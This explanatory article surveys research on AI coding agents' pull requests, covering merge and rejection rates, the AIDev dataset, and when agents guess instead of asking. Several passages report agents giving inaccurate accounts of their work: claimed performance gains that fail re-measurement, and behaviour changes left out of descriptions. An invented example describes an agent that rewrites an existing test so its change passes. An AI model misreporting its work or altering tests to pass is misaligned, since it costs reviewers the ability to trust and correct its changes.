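# How AI coding agents fail when they work with human developers through pull requests

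## How coding agents work with developers through pull requests

A coding agent is a language model that reads a code repository, edits files, runs commands and submits changes with little supervision. GitHub Copilot, OpenAI Codex, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code all work this way. Since 2025 they have sent hundreds of thousands of changes to public software projects through pull requests, as human contributors do. People read the proposed changes afterward, sometimes days later, and reply in writing.

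A repository holds a project's code and the history of changes to it. Developers save each change as a commit, with a short message. To avoid disturbing others, a developer makes commits on a branch, a separate line of work that starts from a copy of the main code. The developer then opens a pull request to propose adding the branch to the main code. The pull request shows the changed lines, called the diff, along with the submitter's description and a discussion thread. Reviewers comment in the thread or beside a particular line. Many projects also run continuous integration (CI), a set of automatic builds and tests that checks each proposed change. A maintainer, who has authority to accept or refuse changes, either merges the pull request, which adds the branch to the main code, or closes it unmerged.

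### Harnesses and context files

On its own, a language model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives the model tools and instructions and sets its limits. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes the usual tools: file access, build and test runs, code search and version control. The model requests a file, and the harness returns the contents. The model then proposes an edit, and the harness applies it, runs the tests and sends the output back to the model. This loop repeats until the model reports that the task is done or the harness stops it.

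Some limits that appear to come from the model are set by the harness. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, Copilot can open only one pull request per task and cannot change two repositories in one run. Its sessions also last at most 59 minutes and cannot be extended, so a change may be half-finished only because the session ran out of time.

A coding agent starts each new session knowing little about how a particular team works. Context files supply some of this knowledge. These are text files in the repository, with names such as AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md or copilot-instructions.md, which the harness loads at the start of a session as standing instructions. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) searched the root directories of 8,370 repositories where agents had contributed and found 2,303 such files in 1,925 repositories, so more than three quarters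 of the projects had none in the root directory. One Python library's file had 21 lines, and another project's had 329. Test procedures appeared in 75.9% of the files and security requirements in 14.8%. If a team leaves an expectation out of the file, the agent has to infer it from the code or from people's comments.

### One exchange, step by step

The following case is invented. An open-source library has a function, `parse_date`, that turns text into dates. A user opens an issue, a public report of a problem, titled "parse_date gets European dates wrong". In the two-line body, the user writes that the function reads 03/04/2025 as 4 March and that they expected 3 April. A developer on the project assigns the issue to a coding agent and turns to other work. That developer is the operator, the person who gives the agent its task.

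The agent starts from what people have written down when it is assigned the issue. Copilot, for instance, receives the issue's title, description and existing comments, and GitHub warns that it does not see comments people add to the issue afterwards. An hour after the assignment, a second user comments on the issue that their billing system depends on the month-first order. The agent will receive this information only if someone repeats it on the pull request. Last year two maintainers also agreed on a call to keep the month-first order until the library's next major version, but neither of them wrote it down, so the agent does not receive that decision either.

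The agent then works alone. According to Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks*, Copilot marks the issue with an eyes emoji, creates a branch, opens a draft pull request, pushes commits as it goes, and requests a review when it finishes. It does all this in a temporary computing environment. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) found that Copilot completed half of its pull requests within 13 minutes in the first half of 2025. When an operator sends a task to Claude Code's cloud service from a terminal, the service normally clones the branch from GitHub instead of using the operator's local copy, so any commits the operator has not yet pushed are missing, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Code on the web*.

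In the date-parser case, the agent finds the line that sets the order and considers either adding an optional `day_first` argument, which would leave existing behaviour unchanged, or swapping the default. It swaps the default, rewrites an old test that expected month-first dates, adds two new tests, and describes the result as "Fix day/month order in parse_date". The description does not mention the other repair. A session log may still contain the agent's reasoning about the two options, but a reviewer who reads only the pull request will not see it.

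When an agent has opened a pull request and its own test run has passed, the project's CI may still not have started. By default, GitHub holds back a project's automatic workflows when Copilot pushes changes, because those workflows can have access to secrets. A person has to inspect the change and click a button to run them. Until then, the only evidence that the tests pass comes from the agent's environment.

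Two days later a maintainer comments: "This changes results for everyone who already calls it. Can we fix the report without touching the default?" Meanwhile, another contributor's pull request has moved all the parsing code into a new file. The agent's branch still edits the old file, so the two versions conflict.

Whether a comment starts the agent again depends on the harness. GitHub's notice *Copilot coding agent* (August 2025) announced that Copilot would respond only when someone with write access to the repository mentions it by name. OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub* explains that mentioning @codex starts a new cloud task. Anthropic says Claude can subscribe to a pull request and act on review comments and CI failures as they arrive. The maintainer's remark names no agent, so it would not start Copilot, but a subscribed Claude session would begin work at once. The thread does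 not show whether an agent ignored a comment or never received it.

If the operator notices and mentions the agent, the agent has to rebuild the situation. According to GitHub, Copilot keeps context from its earlier sessions on the same pull request, whereas OpenAI says only that a Codex task starts with the pull request as context. An agent with only the pull request would have to work out from its own diff why it changed the default. It would also have to discover that the code has moved and think again of the `day_first` argument it once considered, which is very likely what the maintainer wants. It still could not learn about the agreement on the call, because the maintainer said what they wanted but not why.

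Real exchanges are sometimes much faster. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a pull request that Devin opened on the scheduling project cal.com to speed up a slow function. One maintainer commented within three minutes, a second approved it, and the first merged it 1.1 hours after it was opened. The description claimed an 85-fold speed-up, and nobody in the thread reported measuring it again.

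### The operator, the maintainer and the outsider's agent

Every such exchange involves an agent, an operator and a maintainer, though the operator and maintainer can be the same person. The cal.com description names someone with a cal.com address as the requester, so the project's own team was directing the agent. GitHub requires a similar arrangement for Copilot, which operators can use only on repositories to which they have write access. Where a project requires approvals, GitHub does not count the operator's own approval of a Copilot pull request, so someone else must approve it.

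An operator from outside the project has no write access, so they run the agent on a personal copy of the repository and submit the result to maintainers who may never have asked for it. The maintainers do not know what the operator told the agent or whether the operator has read the diff. They may also be unable to trigger the agent themselves, because an @codex mention can work only if the project has set up Codex's cloud service. In that case, their comments go to the operator, who has to pass them on to the agent. If an outsider had submitted the date-parser fix, neither the operator nor the agent could have known about the agreement on the call, whereas a colleague might have heard of it.

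The account name on a pull request isn't enough to tell which setting applies. Copilot, Devin and Google's Jules open pull requests from bot accounts, so someone else merges them. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code use the operator's own account, so a maintainer sees a person's name on the pull request. In the performance fixes that Qi and colleagues studied, the operators of these three agents usually merged the changes too.

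*Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) compares core and peripheral developers, a distinction close to the one between insiders and outsiders. It covers 9,427 closed agent pull requests by 1,701 developers and scores each developer by the share of the project's closed pull requests that they had written or reviewed. Developers above the 80th percentile counted as core and the rest as peripheral. Peripheral developers were more likely to merge agent changes without running any CI checks. However, the score measures experience, not permission to merge, and a peripheral developer who can merge is not an outsider in the sense used here.

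### How live pairing differs

A developer can also use an agent inside a code editor, which programmers call pairing. This "requires your active participation", according to Visual Studio Code's *Explore Agentic Development*. The developer watches the edits appear and can stop them. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, recruited mostly through LinkedIn and the survey platform Prolific. Respondents reported stepping in when the agent misunderstood the task, chose an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had asked for. These mistakes are easy to correct in the first minute. In a pull request, the developer corrects them only after the agent has built the whole change on the mistake, and each correction means another round of waiting.

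Among Wu and colleagues' respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a command, without looking closely.

GitHub presents the written record as an advantage of its cloud agent. It argues that decisions in live sessions are "untracked and lost to time unless committed", while the cloud agent leaves commits and logs. These do show what the agent did, but they don't include what the maintainers know and have never written down. In a live session, the developer could supply that knowledge immediately.

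The two ways of working are also less distinct than they were. According to GitHub, an operator can now open a running Copilot session and type new instructions under the log. A Claude Code cloud session that asks a question can wait until the operator answers. Both features help the operator, but a maintainer who first sees the change as a finished pull request is too late to use them.

### The AIDev dataset

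Most observational studies of agent pull requests draw on one public dataset, AIDev. Its first release, in July 2025, held 456,535 pull requests. The version that Li and colleagues published in 2026 has 932,791, from 116,211 repositories, with a cut-off of 1 August 2025. Researchers mostly use a subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars, which are GitHub users' bookmarks and a rough sign of popularity. AIDev includes the comments, reviews, commits, diffs and timeline of events only for this subset. Qi and colleagues use a later release, which runs to 24 October 2025 and adds Jules as a sixth agent. It contains 2.7 million pull requests, 71,677 of them in repositories with more than 100 stars.

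Li and colleagues find agent pull requests by searching GitHub for traces that each product leaves. The counts in the table, for the subset of 33,596, come from Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*

| Agent | Trace that AIDev searches for | Account that opens the pull request | Pull requests in subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | branch name starts with "codex/" | operator's | 21,799 | 64.9% |
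| GitHub Copilot | branch name starts with "copilot/", plus a check of the account name | bot | 4,970 | 14.8% |
| Devin | Devin's bot account | bot | 4,827 | 14.4% |
| Cursor | branch name starts with "cursor/" | operator's | 1,541 | 4.6% |
| Claude Code | the line "Co-Authored-By: Claude" | operator's | 459 | 1.4% |

An average over this subset mainly reflects Codex, and the agents differ a great deal. Maintainers or operators merged 83% of Codex's pull requests and 43% of Copilot's. *VeeReview* (2026) points out that a proportional 10% sample would contain only 46 Claude Code pull requests. That is too few to answer most questions about that agent.

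Searching for these traces can miss agent pull requests. AIDev can find Claude Code pull requests only by their co-author line, so every one that *AgenTag* (2026) examined has that line. If an operator deletes it, the pull request is missing from the data. A trace also does not prove that the agent wrote the code. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) calls the code "agent-attributed" because AIDev labels it from the pull request's metadata, and nobody has established who wrote each line of code.

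It is even harder to tell how closely a person supervised the agent. AIDev gives a Codex change the same label whether its operator tested it for an hour before submitting it or never looked at it. *Will It Survive?* (2026) sorts the agents into supervised assistants and the autonomous Devin, with the caveat that this grouping is based on how vendors offer the products and cannot show how anyone supervised a given pull request. Some submissions were also never serious proposals. Cynthia and colleagues describe a developer who asked Copilot for an experimental draft, cancelled the run after seeing the first output, and closed the pull request.

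The operator's request is also often missing. Li and colleagues list no table of operators' prompts among their main tables, and they record 4,923 links between pull requests and issues, so at most about 15% of the pull requests in the subset have a linked issue. For the rest, researchers have to infer the request from the agent's own description to check whether the agent did what its operator asked.

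Comparing agents with human developers is also difficult. AIDev's sample of 6,618 human pull requests comes from repositories with more than 500 stars, a higher threshold than it uses for agent pull requests, and doesn't include diffs or commit messages. *VeeReview* tried to match 3,760 agent pull requests with human ones from the same repositories, but 2,194 of the agent pull requests had no eligible match.

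Finally, the data are old for this technology. The subset's pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, according to *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026), and both models and harnesses have changed since. GitHub's rule that Copilot responds only to a mention by name came four days after the August cut-off, so all the Copilot pull requests in the subset were opened when the agent could still take a reviewer's passing remark as an instruction. Findings about how Copilot handled comments in those threads partly describe a harness that GitHub has since replaced, though findings about what maintainers wanted from a change have probably aged better.

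## When a rejected pull request counts as an agent's failure

GitHub records every pull request as open, merged or closed without a merge. Researchers usually call the last group rejected, whether a person or an automatic rule closed them. An agent fails when its change or its conduct has a fault that it could have avoided with the information, tools and permissions available to it, so a rejected pull request is not always the agent's failure. Information counts as available if the agent could have looked it up, which includes a contribution guide stored in the repository but not a decision that nobody wrote down.

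In the invented date-parser case, the agent had to rewrite an existing test before it could swap the default order. The test was evidence that the project expected month-first dates, so swapping the default was a failure. The swap also went against an agreement that two maintainers had reached on a call, but that doesn't count as a failure because the agent had no way to know about the agreement.

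Many rejections involve no such fault. The pull request may have been rejected because no reviewer looked at it, or because the project changed its plans and merged a different fix. Some operators only wanted to see what the agent would do. Sometimes the service broke down. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) has a separate category for these provider failures, in which the agent produced no code.

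Qi and colleagues describe a rejection in the crewAI project that the code itself can hardly explain. Devin opened a pull request to delete two lines that, according to its description, put tool results into a model's prompt twice. A maintainer's account posted a review written by AI agents, but nobody approved the change, and Devin closed the pull request for inactivity after eight days. Four weeks later, a human developer opened one to delete the same two lines. Another contributor approved it within seven minutes, and the developer merged it 14 minutes after opening it.

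### Merge rates by agent and by task

Ehsani and colleagues report that maintainers or operators had merged 71.5% of the 33,596 agent pull requests in AIDev's subset of popular projects when the data ended. Their rates count pull requests that were still open as not merged. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) excludes open pull requests and adds AIDev's sample of human pull requests.

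| Pull requests by | Merged, as a share of all | Merged, as a share of closed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 82.6% | 85.8% |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 74.6% |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 71.3% |
| Devin | 53.8% | 55.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43.0% | 55.0% |
| Human developers | not given | 82.6% |

This change alone raises Copilot by twelve points, enough to match Devin, because more than a fifth of Copilot's pull requests were still open.

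Merge rates also vary by type of task. Ehsani and colleagues report rates of 84% for documentation, 79% for CI configuration and 74% for build changes, against 64% for bug fixes and 55% for performance work. But the mix of tasks does not explain the gaps between agents. For bug fixes alone, the rate was 82% for Codex, 68% for Cursor, 57% for Claude Code, 43% for Devin and 42% for Copilot.

These figures should not be read as a ranking, because the agents' work is not judged by the same people. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code submit work from the operator's own account, whereas Copilot and Devin use bot accounts and leave the merge to someone else. Among the merged performance fixes that Qi and colleagues studied, operators merged their own agent's work in 81% of cases for Codex, 95% for Cursor and 84% for Claude Code. They made 209 of these 306 merges within an hour of opening the pull request,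 and 97% of those 209 have no human comment. A high rate for Codex therefore partly means that operators accepted work they had asked for.

The agents also work in different projects. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, examined 392 repositories with at least ten agent pull requests each and found that 285 had pull requests from only one of the five agents. Comparing agents by pooling pull requests from all repositories therefore largely means comparing different groups of projects.

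The agents' order also changes with the sample. Among the performance fixes that Qi and colleagues studied, Claude Code tied with Codex at 73%, and Cursor (42%) ranked below Copilot (50%). In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) found that people merged 83.8% of 567 closed Claude Code pull requests from early 2025, about twelve percentage points more than in the table above.

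### The reasons people found in the threads

Several groups of researchers read individual pull requests to learn why maintainers had closed them. Ehsani and colleagues sampled 600 rejected pull requests, spread across the five agents, and assigned each one main reason for its rejection. Two annotators first labelled 50 and agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.) They revised the categories, reached a kappa of 0.91 over the first 100, and then labelled the rest.

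Of the 600 pull requests, the largest group, 228 (38%), had received no meaningful human attention before they closed. Another 142 (23%) duplicated work in a different pull request, and 99 (17%) failed the project's automatic builds or tests. The annotators also found 19 incorrect and 15 incomplete implementations, 24 features that the project did not want, and 13 submissions without functional content, some of them openly titled as tests. Only nine were rejected mainly because the agent had ignored or misunderstood a reviewer's instructions. The 600 include 38 pull requests that had disappeared or become inaccessible before the annotators could read them.

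A pull request labeled "never reviewed" may still be the agent's failure. A maintainer who sees several failed checks may decide not to read any further, and a scheme that allows one reason per pull request can record the lack of review or the failed checks, but not both. Ehsani and colleagues found that each additional failed check was associated with about 15% lower odds of a merge.

Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, asked more directly whether the agent was at fault. They took closed pull requests from projects with at least 500 stars, removed those that only bots had reviewed, and classified 353 rejections by hand. Two annotators judged each rejection independently, with a kappa of about 0.90, and the team labelled ambiguous cases "unknown". They counted 126 clear agent failures (35.7%), 110 rejections for workflow reasons (31.2%)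 and 117 unknown cases (33.1%).

The study counted a rejected pull request as an agent failure only if there was a visible technical sign, such as a failing test or a reviewer's comment that the change did not work. It classified duplicates, replaced changes, inactivity and trial submissions as workflow reasons for rejection. Under this rule, a working change that the project never wanted would probably not count as a failure, even if the agent could easily have seen that it was unwanted. The 35.7% figure is therefore closer to a measure of technical failures than of all failures.

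Nakashima and colleagues sampled 109 rejected pull requests from each of the five agents and 109 from human developers, 654 in total, and looked for the reason in the review discussion. They found no stated reason in 67.9% of them. The share was 69.0% for agents and 62.4% for people, so maintainers and contributors often close human work without explanation too. A missing explanation does not always mean that a reviewer neglected the pull request, since some contributors closed their own on the day they opened it.

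Seven of the categories occurred only among the agents' pull requests, and together they contain about 28 of the 545 agent rejections. They include excessive size, no added value and distrust of AI-generated code, as well as "deferred" and "not sure", which describe no fault. Excessive size is one of the two largest, with eight cases, seven of them from Claude Code. If size accounted for the same share of human rejections, a sample of 109 would still contain no such case about one time in five. The five smaller categories have between one and six cases each, so their absence from the human sample is even weaker evidence of a difference.

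Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026) studied 326 rejected bug-fix pull requests in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*. They spent about 100 hours examining the code changes, commit history and circumstances of closure as well as the comments. Another pull request had already resolved the problem in 22.1% of cases, tests had failed in 18.1%, and the fix was wrong or incomplete in 15.3%. Only 4.0% had no rationale that they could find, and no reviewer had engaged with a further 4.6%.

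| Study | Rejections coded | Technical fault | No reason found, or no review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ehsani and colleagues | 600 | 22% | 38% |
| Peralta and colleagues | 353 | 36% | 33% |
| Alam and colleagues | 326, bug fixes only | 39% | 9% |
| Nakashima and colleagues | 545, agents only | 2% | 69% |
| Watanabe and colleagues | 92, Claude Code only | 4% | 64% |

The figures in the last two columns vary too much to be explained by differences between the pull requests alone. Nakashima and colleagues started from Watanabe and colleagues' list of reasons, which has no category for failed tests, and identified each reason from what people had written. If an agent's change fails the tests and the maintainer closes the pull request without comment, Nakashima and colleagues would classify the rejection as "unknown", whereas Peralta and colleagues would count it as an agent failure. The better estimates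 come from the three studies that took test results into account, which attributed between 22% and 39% of rejections to technical faults.

### From rejections to all pull requests

Estimating how often agents fail requires the rejection rate as well as the share of rejections that showed a failure. In Peralta and colleagues' data, people rejected 3,620 of 9,799 pull requests, or 36.9%. Multiplying this by the 35.7% of rejections that showed a clear agent failure gives about 13 in every 100 pull requests. If every unknown case was also a failure, the share of rejections counted as failures would rise to 68.8%, and the result to about 25 in 100.

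Both results depend on the 353 coded rejections being representative of all 3,620. The sample matches the full set by agent, with Devin accounting for 43% of both and Codex for 32% of both. It is not known whether it also matches by project or task. If the sample behaves like a simple random one, chance alone means the lower figure could be anywhere from 11 to 15.

The sum also counts every merged pull request as free of failure, which is too generous to the agents. The results don't generalize to AIDev as a whole, because people rejected 37% of the pull requests in this set but only 23% of the closed pull requests in the larger subset of projects with more than 100 stars.

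In this dataset, people merged 71% of Codex's pull requests, 59% of Copilot's and 54% of Devin's, but the same calculation for each agent puts clear failures at about 14 in 100 pull requests for Codex, 14 for Copilot and 11 for Devin. Devin had more rejections, but the annotators attributed a larger share of them to workflow. One likely reason is that Devin automatically closes inactive pull requests, which Nakashima and colleagues found caused 32% of its rejections. With samples of only 57 to 153 rejections per agent, these differences are too small to support a ranking.

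### Duplicates as a test of the definition

Peralta and colleagues classify duplicates as a workflow problem outside the agent's responsibility, which is right for only some of them. If the other pull request was already visible when the agent began, an agent that could have found it by searching the repository but didn't search has failed, though the operator who assigned the task could also have checked. If the other pull request appeared afterwards, the agent could not have known. An operator may also have assigned the same task to several agents, planning to keep the best result and discard the rest.

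The studies do not separate these situations. Alam and colleagues use one category for problems that another pull request resolved "earlier or in parallel". Ehsani and colleagues describe a pull request that was closed because a later one combined all the related changes, which does not suggest that the agent overlooked anything. Neither group reports how often the competing work came first.

In Ehsani and colleagues' sample, faulty code and disregarded instructions together account for 142 rejections, and duplicates account for another 142, so counting every duplicate as a failure would double the total. It would also push Peralta and colleagues' result above 25 in 100, because that figure adds the unknown cases but none of the workflow cases. They do not say how many of their 110 workflow cases were duplicates, so the size of the increase is unknown.

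### Why a merge is not proof of success

A merge shows that someone accepted the change, sometimes after very little inspection. The owner of wavesurfer.js, an audio library, merged a Codex fix four minutes after opening the pull request. The fix was supposed to cache frequency data so that zooming would not recompute it. Qi and colleagues read the code and found that it checks a cache field but never writes to it, so the library still recomputes the data whenever it draws from decoded audio.

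They also tested 30 merged performance fixes that had changed at least one test. They built the code from before and after each fix and ran the same operation on both versions twelve times at each of three workload sizes. To pass, a fix had to improve median performance at the largest size by at least 5%, by a statistically clear margin, and reach any improvement figure given in its description. Eighteen passed, three improved performance by less than their descriptions claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made the code slower.

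Fourteen of the 30 fixes also changed what the program does in a way that their descriptions did not mention. One altered a permission check so that it could refuse access that a parent role grants. Another introduced a faster search that missed some stored entries, a bug that the project later repaired. In 17 of the 28 cases where the tests that came with a fix would run on the old code, they passed there too, so they could not have shown whether the fix worked. Qi and colleagues chose fixes that they could build and measure in isolation, which favours small changes whose gains vanish easily. The rate of nine in 30 may therefore be too high for merged performance fixes in general.

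The researchers also re-ran 23 rejected fixes whose descriptions reported a measurement. Six delivered at least half of the claimed improvement, or a clear gain where the description gave no number. Four delivered part of the improvement, and 13 delivered none. One of the six, a change to a project called kibo, cut the number of times a chart redraws by a factor of 37. These tests were shorter than those on merged fixes and followed a different rule, so the two success rates are not comparable. They still show that people rejected some fixes that worked, and a reader can't tell which ones from the rejection alone.

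A merged pull request sometimes also includes other people's work. Of the 364 merged pull requests in Peralta and colleagues' sample, 56 (15.4%) were revised before merging, 28 by the agent in response to feedback and 28 by a reviewer who added commits. Reviewers added commits to 16 of Copilot's 49 merged pull requests. In Watanabe and colleagues' comparison, 45.1% of merged Claude Code pull requests had commits after the initial submission, compared with 41.5% of those that people wrote without the tool. Revision is an ordinary part of review, so needing it is not in itself a failure.

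Reverts, commits that undo earlier ones, look like better evidence that accepted work was bad. In *When AI Code Doesn’t Stick*, Oukay, Begoug and colleagues (2026) found at least one reverting commit in 2.66% of 33,580 agent pull requests. The rate ranged from 0.7% for Codex to 7.6% for Copilot. In the 500 reverting commits they read, the most common causes were side effects and overengineering (22.3%), incorrect functionality (22.1%), poor code quality (17.7%) and trouble with dependencies, the outside packages a program relies on (12.5%).

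However, a reverting commit in a pull request does not necessarily mean that the project merged the pull request and later withdrew it, because an agent or reviewer can undo a step during review. The 2.66% is therefore not a failure rate for merged code, and the causes of the reverts are more informative than the percentage. Copilot's higher figure may partly reflect that reviewers do more work on its pull requests.

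Later corrections are another way to judge agent code. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) summarises an analysis by Rahman and Shihab, who found that developers modify agent code less often than human code, but when they do, they are more often correcting it than adapting it to new needs. Infrequent changes could mean that the code is sound or that nobody is using it.

### How much depends on the repository

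Some repositories merge nearly everything that agents send, and others merge almost nothing. Russo measured this with a multilevel model, which splits the variation in an outcome into variance between repositories (τ²) and variance among pull requests in the same repository (σ²). The repository's share is τ² / (τ² + σ²). Russo adjusted for the agent, the size and type of the change, and project traits such as popularity and age, and found a share of about 0.39 for the time until a pull request is merged or closed. With a similar adjustment, the share for rejection was 0.26.

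For rejection, the share of 0.26 implies a τ² of about 1.16, because the model for yes-or-no outcomes fixes σ² at about 3.29. The standard deviation between repositories is then about 1.08 in log-odds, so a repository one standard deviation stricter than average has nearly three times the average odds of rejecting a comparable agent pull request. But about three quarters of the variation is among pull requests in the same repository, where the agent's own work can make a difference.

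Whether a person's pull request is rejected also depends on the repository, but less than it does for an agent's. In 280 repositories with at least ten pull requests from each group, the repository accounted for 0.27 of the variation in rejection for agents and 0.13 for people. Russo could not adjust this comparison for which agent was used, and since most repositories receive pull requests from only one agent, part of the difference may come from the agents. Written policies explain almost none of the difference, because only seven of 316 repositories had one in force for agent contributions.

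Past decisions are a better guide to how a repository will respond. For each performance fix, Qi and colleagues calculated the share of earlier agent pull requests that the repository had merged. People merged 33% of the fixes where that share was at most 40%, and 84% where it was above 91%. The share was a better predictor of the outcome than the type of inefficiency, the tests or the measurements in the fix. A repository may have merged few agent pull requests because the work was poor, so a low share doesn't necessarily reflect prejudice against agents.

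The gap between agents and people depends on the setting in the same way. Watanabe and colleagues compared the Claude Code pull requests with 567 that the same developers had written without it for the same projects. The merge rate was 83.8% for the Claude Code pull requests and 91.0% for the others, and the median time to merge was just over an hour for both. In five repositories that Qi and colleagues examined, where nearly all the agent pull requests came from Devin's bot account, the merge rate was 41% for agents and 80% for people.

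Much of that wider gap comes from who is allowed to merge. Once someone other than the author had approved a pull request, maintainers merged 95% of those from agents and 96% of those from humans. Without such approval, 61% of human pull requests were merged, mostly by their own authors, compared with 12% of agent pull requests. If only merges by someone other than the author are counted, the merge rate was 39% for agents and 35% for humans. Reviewers approved 35% of agent pull requests and 53% of human ones, but the data do not show whether the code or the bot account put them off.

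There is some evidence that the code itself affects whether a pull request is merged. Qi and colleagues gave a language model 40 pairs of performance fixes without revealing the outcomes. Each pair had one merged and one rejected fix by the same agent in the same repository. The model chose the merged fix as better in 33 pairs. It labeled the rejected fix as adding more components, such as new caches and helper modules, in 25 pairs, and the merged fix in nine. The 33 out of 40 could overstate how visible the difference was to a maintainer, because the merged fixes may have included improvements from review and the model may have been trained on the public threads.

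Deleted lines also made up a larger share of the changed lines in merged fixes (26%) than in rejected ones (15%), which suggests that maintainers preferred fixes that replaced code to fixes that added more. This preference was clear in repositories that had merged between 40% and 91% of earlier agent pull requests. Qi and colleagues could not detect it in repositories that had merged a smaller share, so a rejection there is weak evidence about the quality of the agent's work.

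## Guessing at an unclear request instead of asking

In the date-parser case, the agent considered adding an optional argument or changing the default. Either would have addressed the complaint in the issue, but only the optional argument would have kept existing results the same. The agent changed the default without asking whether it was acceptable for those results to change.

A request is underspecified when it allows changes that behave differently and the requester would accept only some of them. Some open choices, such as the name of a helper function, are harmless because nobody minds which option the agent picks. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) builds this distinction into an agent's instructions. Before each action, the agent rates its uncertainty about the request from 0 to 1, and it must ask for clarification if the rating is above a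 set threshold. For any open choice, it has to consider whether a real user would be happy with every valid option or probably had a particular one in mind.

*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) runs code to check whether a choice affects behaviour at all. For each possible question, a model writes two plausible answers and then three programs for each answer. All six programs run on the same inputs, of which there are at least seven. An output counts only if two of the three programs for an answer agree on it, which guards against a bug in one program. The question is kept if the two answers lead to different outputs on at least one input. With 03/04/2025 as an input, "May the default order change?" would pass this test, but a question about the helper function's name would not.

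To avoid a bad guess, an agent has to notice that information is missing, ask a question specific enough to get it, and use the answer correctly in the code. These are separate abilities. An agent that asks "Can you provide more details?" has noticed a gap but left the maintainer to work out what is missing, and an agent that gets a clear answer can still misread it.

### What a question costs when the reply takes a day

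A developer can answer a question in a few seconds during a live session, but may take a day to reply on a pull request. An agent can often write the whole change in 15 minutes, so guessing can seem better than waiting for an answer.

Suppose, for illustration, that a maintainer needs 3 minutes to answer a question, and 30 minutes to review a wrong pull request and explain the problem. If the agent's guess is right with probability p, guessing takes an average of 30(1 − p) minutes of the maintainer's time, while asking always takes 3 minutes. Asking therefore saves the maintainer time when 3 < 30(1 − p), that is, when the guess is less than 90% likely to be right.

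The calculation for waiting time is different. Asking always adds a day, while guessing adds a day only when the guess is wrong.

| Chance that the guess is right | Maintainer's time if the agent guesses | Maintainer's time if it asks | Average wait if it guesses | Wait if it asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 minutes | 3 minutes | 0.5 days | 1 day |
| 80% | 6 minutes | 3 minutes | 0.2 days | 1 day |
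| 90% | 3 minutes | 3 minutes | 0.1 days | 1 day |
| 95% | 1.5 minutes | 3 minutes | 0.05 days | 1 day |

An operator who wants a change quickly and will not review it benefits when the agent guesses at an unclear request, even if the guess is as likely to be wrong as right. In that case, the maintainer who has to review the change would rather answer a question. But the operator writes the agent's instructions, so the maintainer's preference may not affect what the agent does.

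Someone who is both operator and maintainer has to weigh extra work against waiting. If they would do w more minutes of work to avoid a day's wait, asking is better when 3 + w < (1 − p)(30 + w), or p < 27/(30 + w). At w = 0 the threshold is 90%, the same as the maintainer's. At w = 30 it drops to 45%, so even someone who has to deal with every mistake may reasonably want the agent to guess.

The maintainer's 90% threshold applies only if the agent's questions draw out the missing fact and the maintainer spots wrong guesses. If only half of the questions work, the threshold falls to 80%. A mistake that gets merged can take far more than 30 minutes to fix, which is a reason to ask more often. A wrong guess is also more likely when a request leaves several points open. If there are three unrelated points and the agent is 90% sure of each, all three guesses are right only 73% of the time. Asking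 all three questions in one message still adds only one day of delay.

The timing of an answer also matters. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed information from 84 task descriptions and gave it to agents at fixed points in their work. On a set of short tool-use tasks, information about the goal raised the success rate (at least one success in three attempts) from 40% to 78% when it arrived after 10% of the usual number of steps. When it arrived at 30%, the success rate was 50%, and at 70% it no longer helped. Information about which data to use still helped somewhat until about halfway, but agents that received it at 90% did worse than agents that never received it.

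Code-repair tasks were more forgiving of late answers. Supplying a missing rule or limit when the agent was 90% of the way through still raised the success rate from 56% to 68%, though the study included only 18 of these tasks. But if an agent asks about the goal, keeps working and finishes within minutes, a next-day reply will arrive after the whole change is built. The agent should therefore ask about the goal before it starts and wait for the reply.

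### Whether agents notice that something is missing

Agents that decide for themselves when to ask leave out most of the questions they need answered. Fang and colleagues gave current models 419 underspecified programming problems and 80 complete ones, and allowed up to five questions on each. GPT-5.5 asked 15% of the questions that the problems required, Grok 4.5 asked 16% and Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 32%. Of the questions GPT-5.5 did ask, 59% matched a required one, so its main weakness was failing to ask.

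Models also differ in how often they ask. Gulati and colleagues gave three slightly older models a tool for asking the user questions and ran each model through 100 sessions across seven office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked something in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they did ask, GPT-5.2's first question came 43% of the way through on average and Claude's 50%, which was too late for most questions about the goal.

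When Fang and colleagues used the filter described above, GPT-5.5 asked 37% of the required questions, up from 15%, but the share of its programs that passed the tests rose only from 62.5% to 64.6%. Either the model had already guessed many of the missing details correctly, or the tests did not depend on them.

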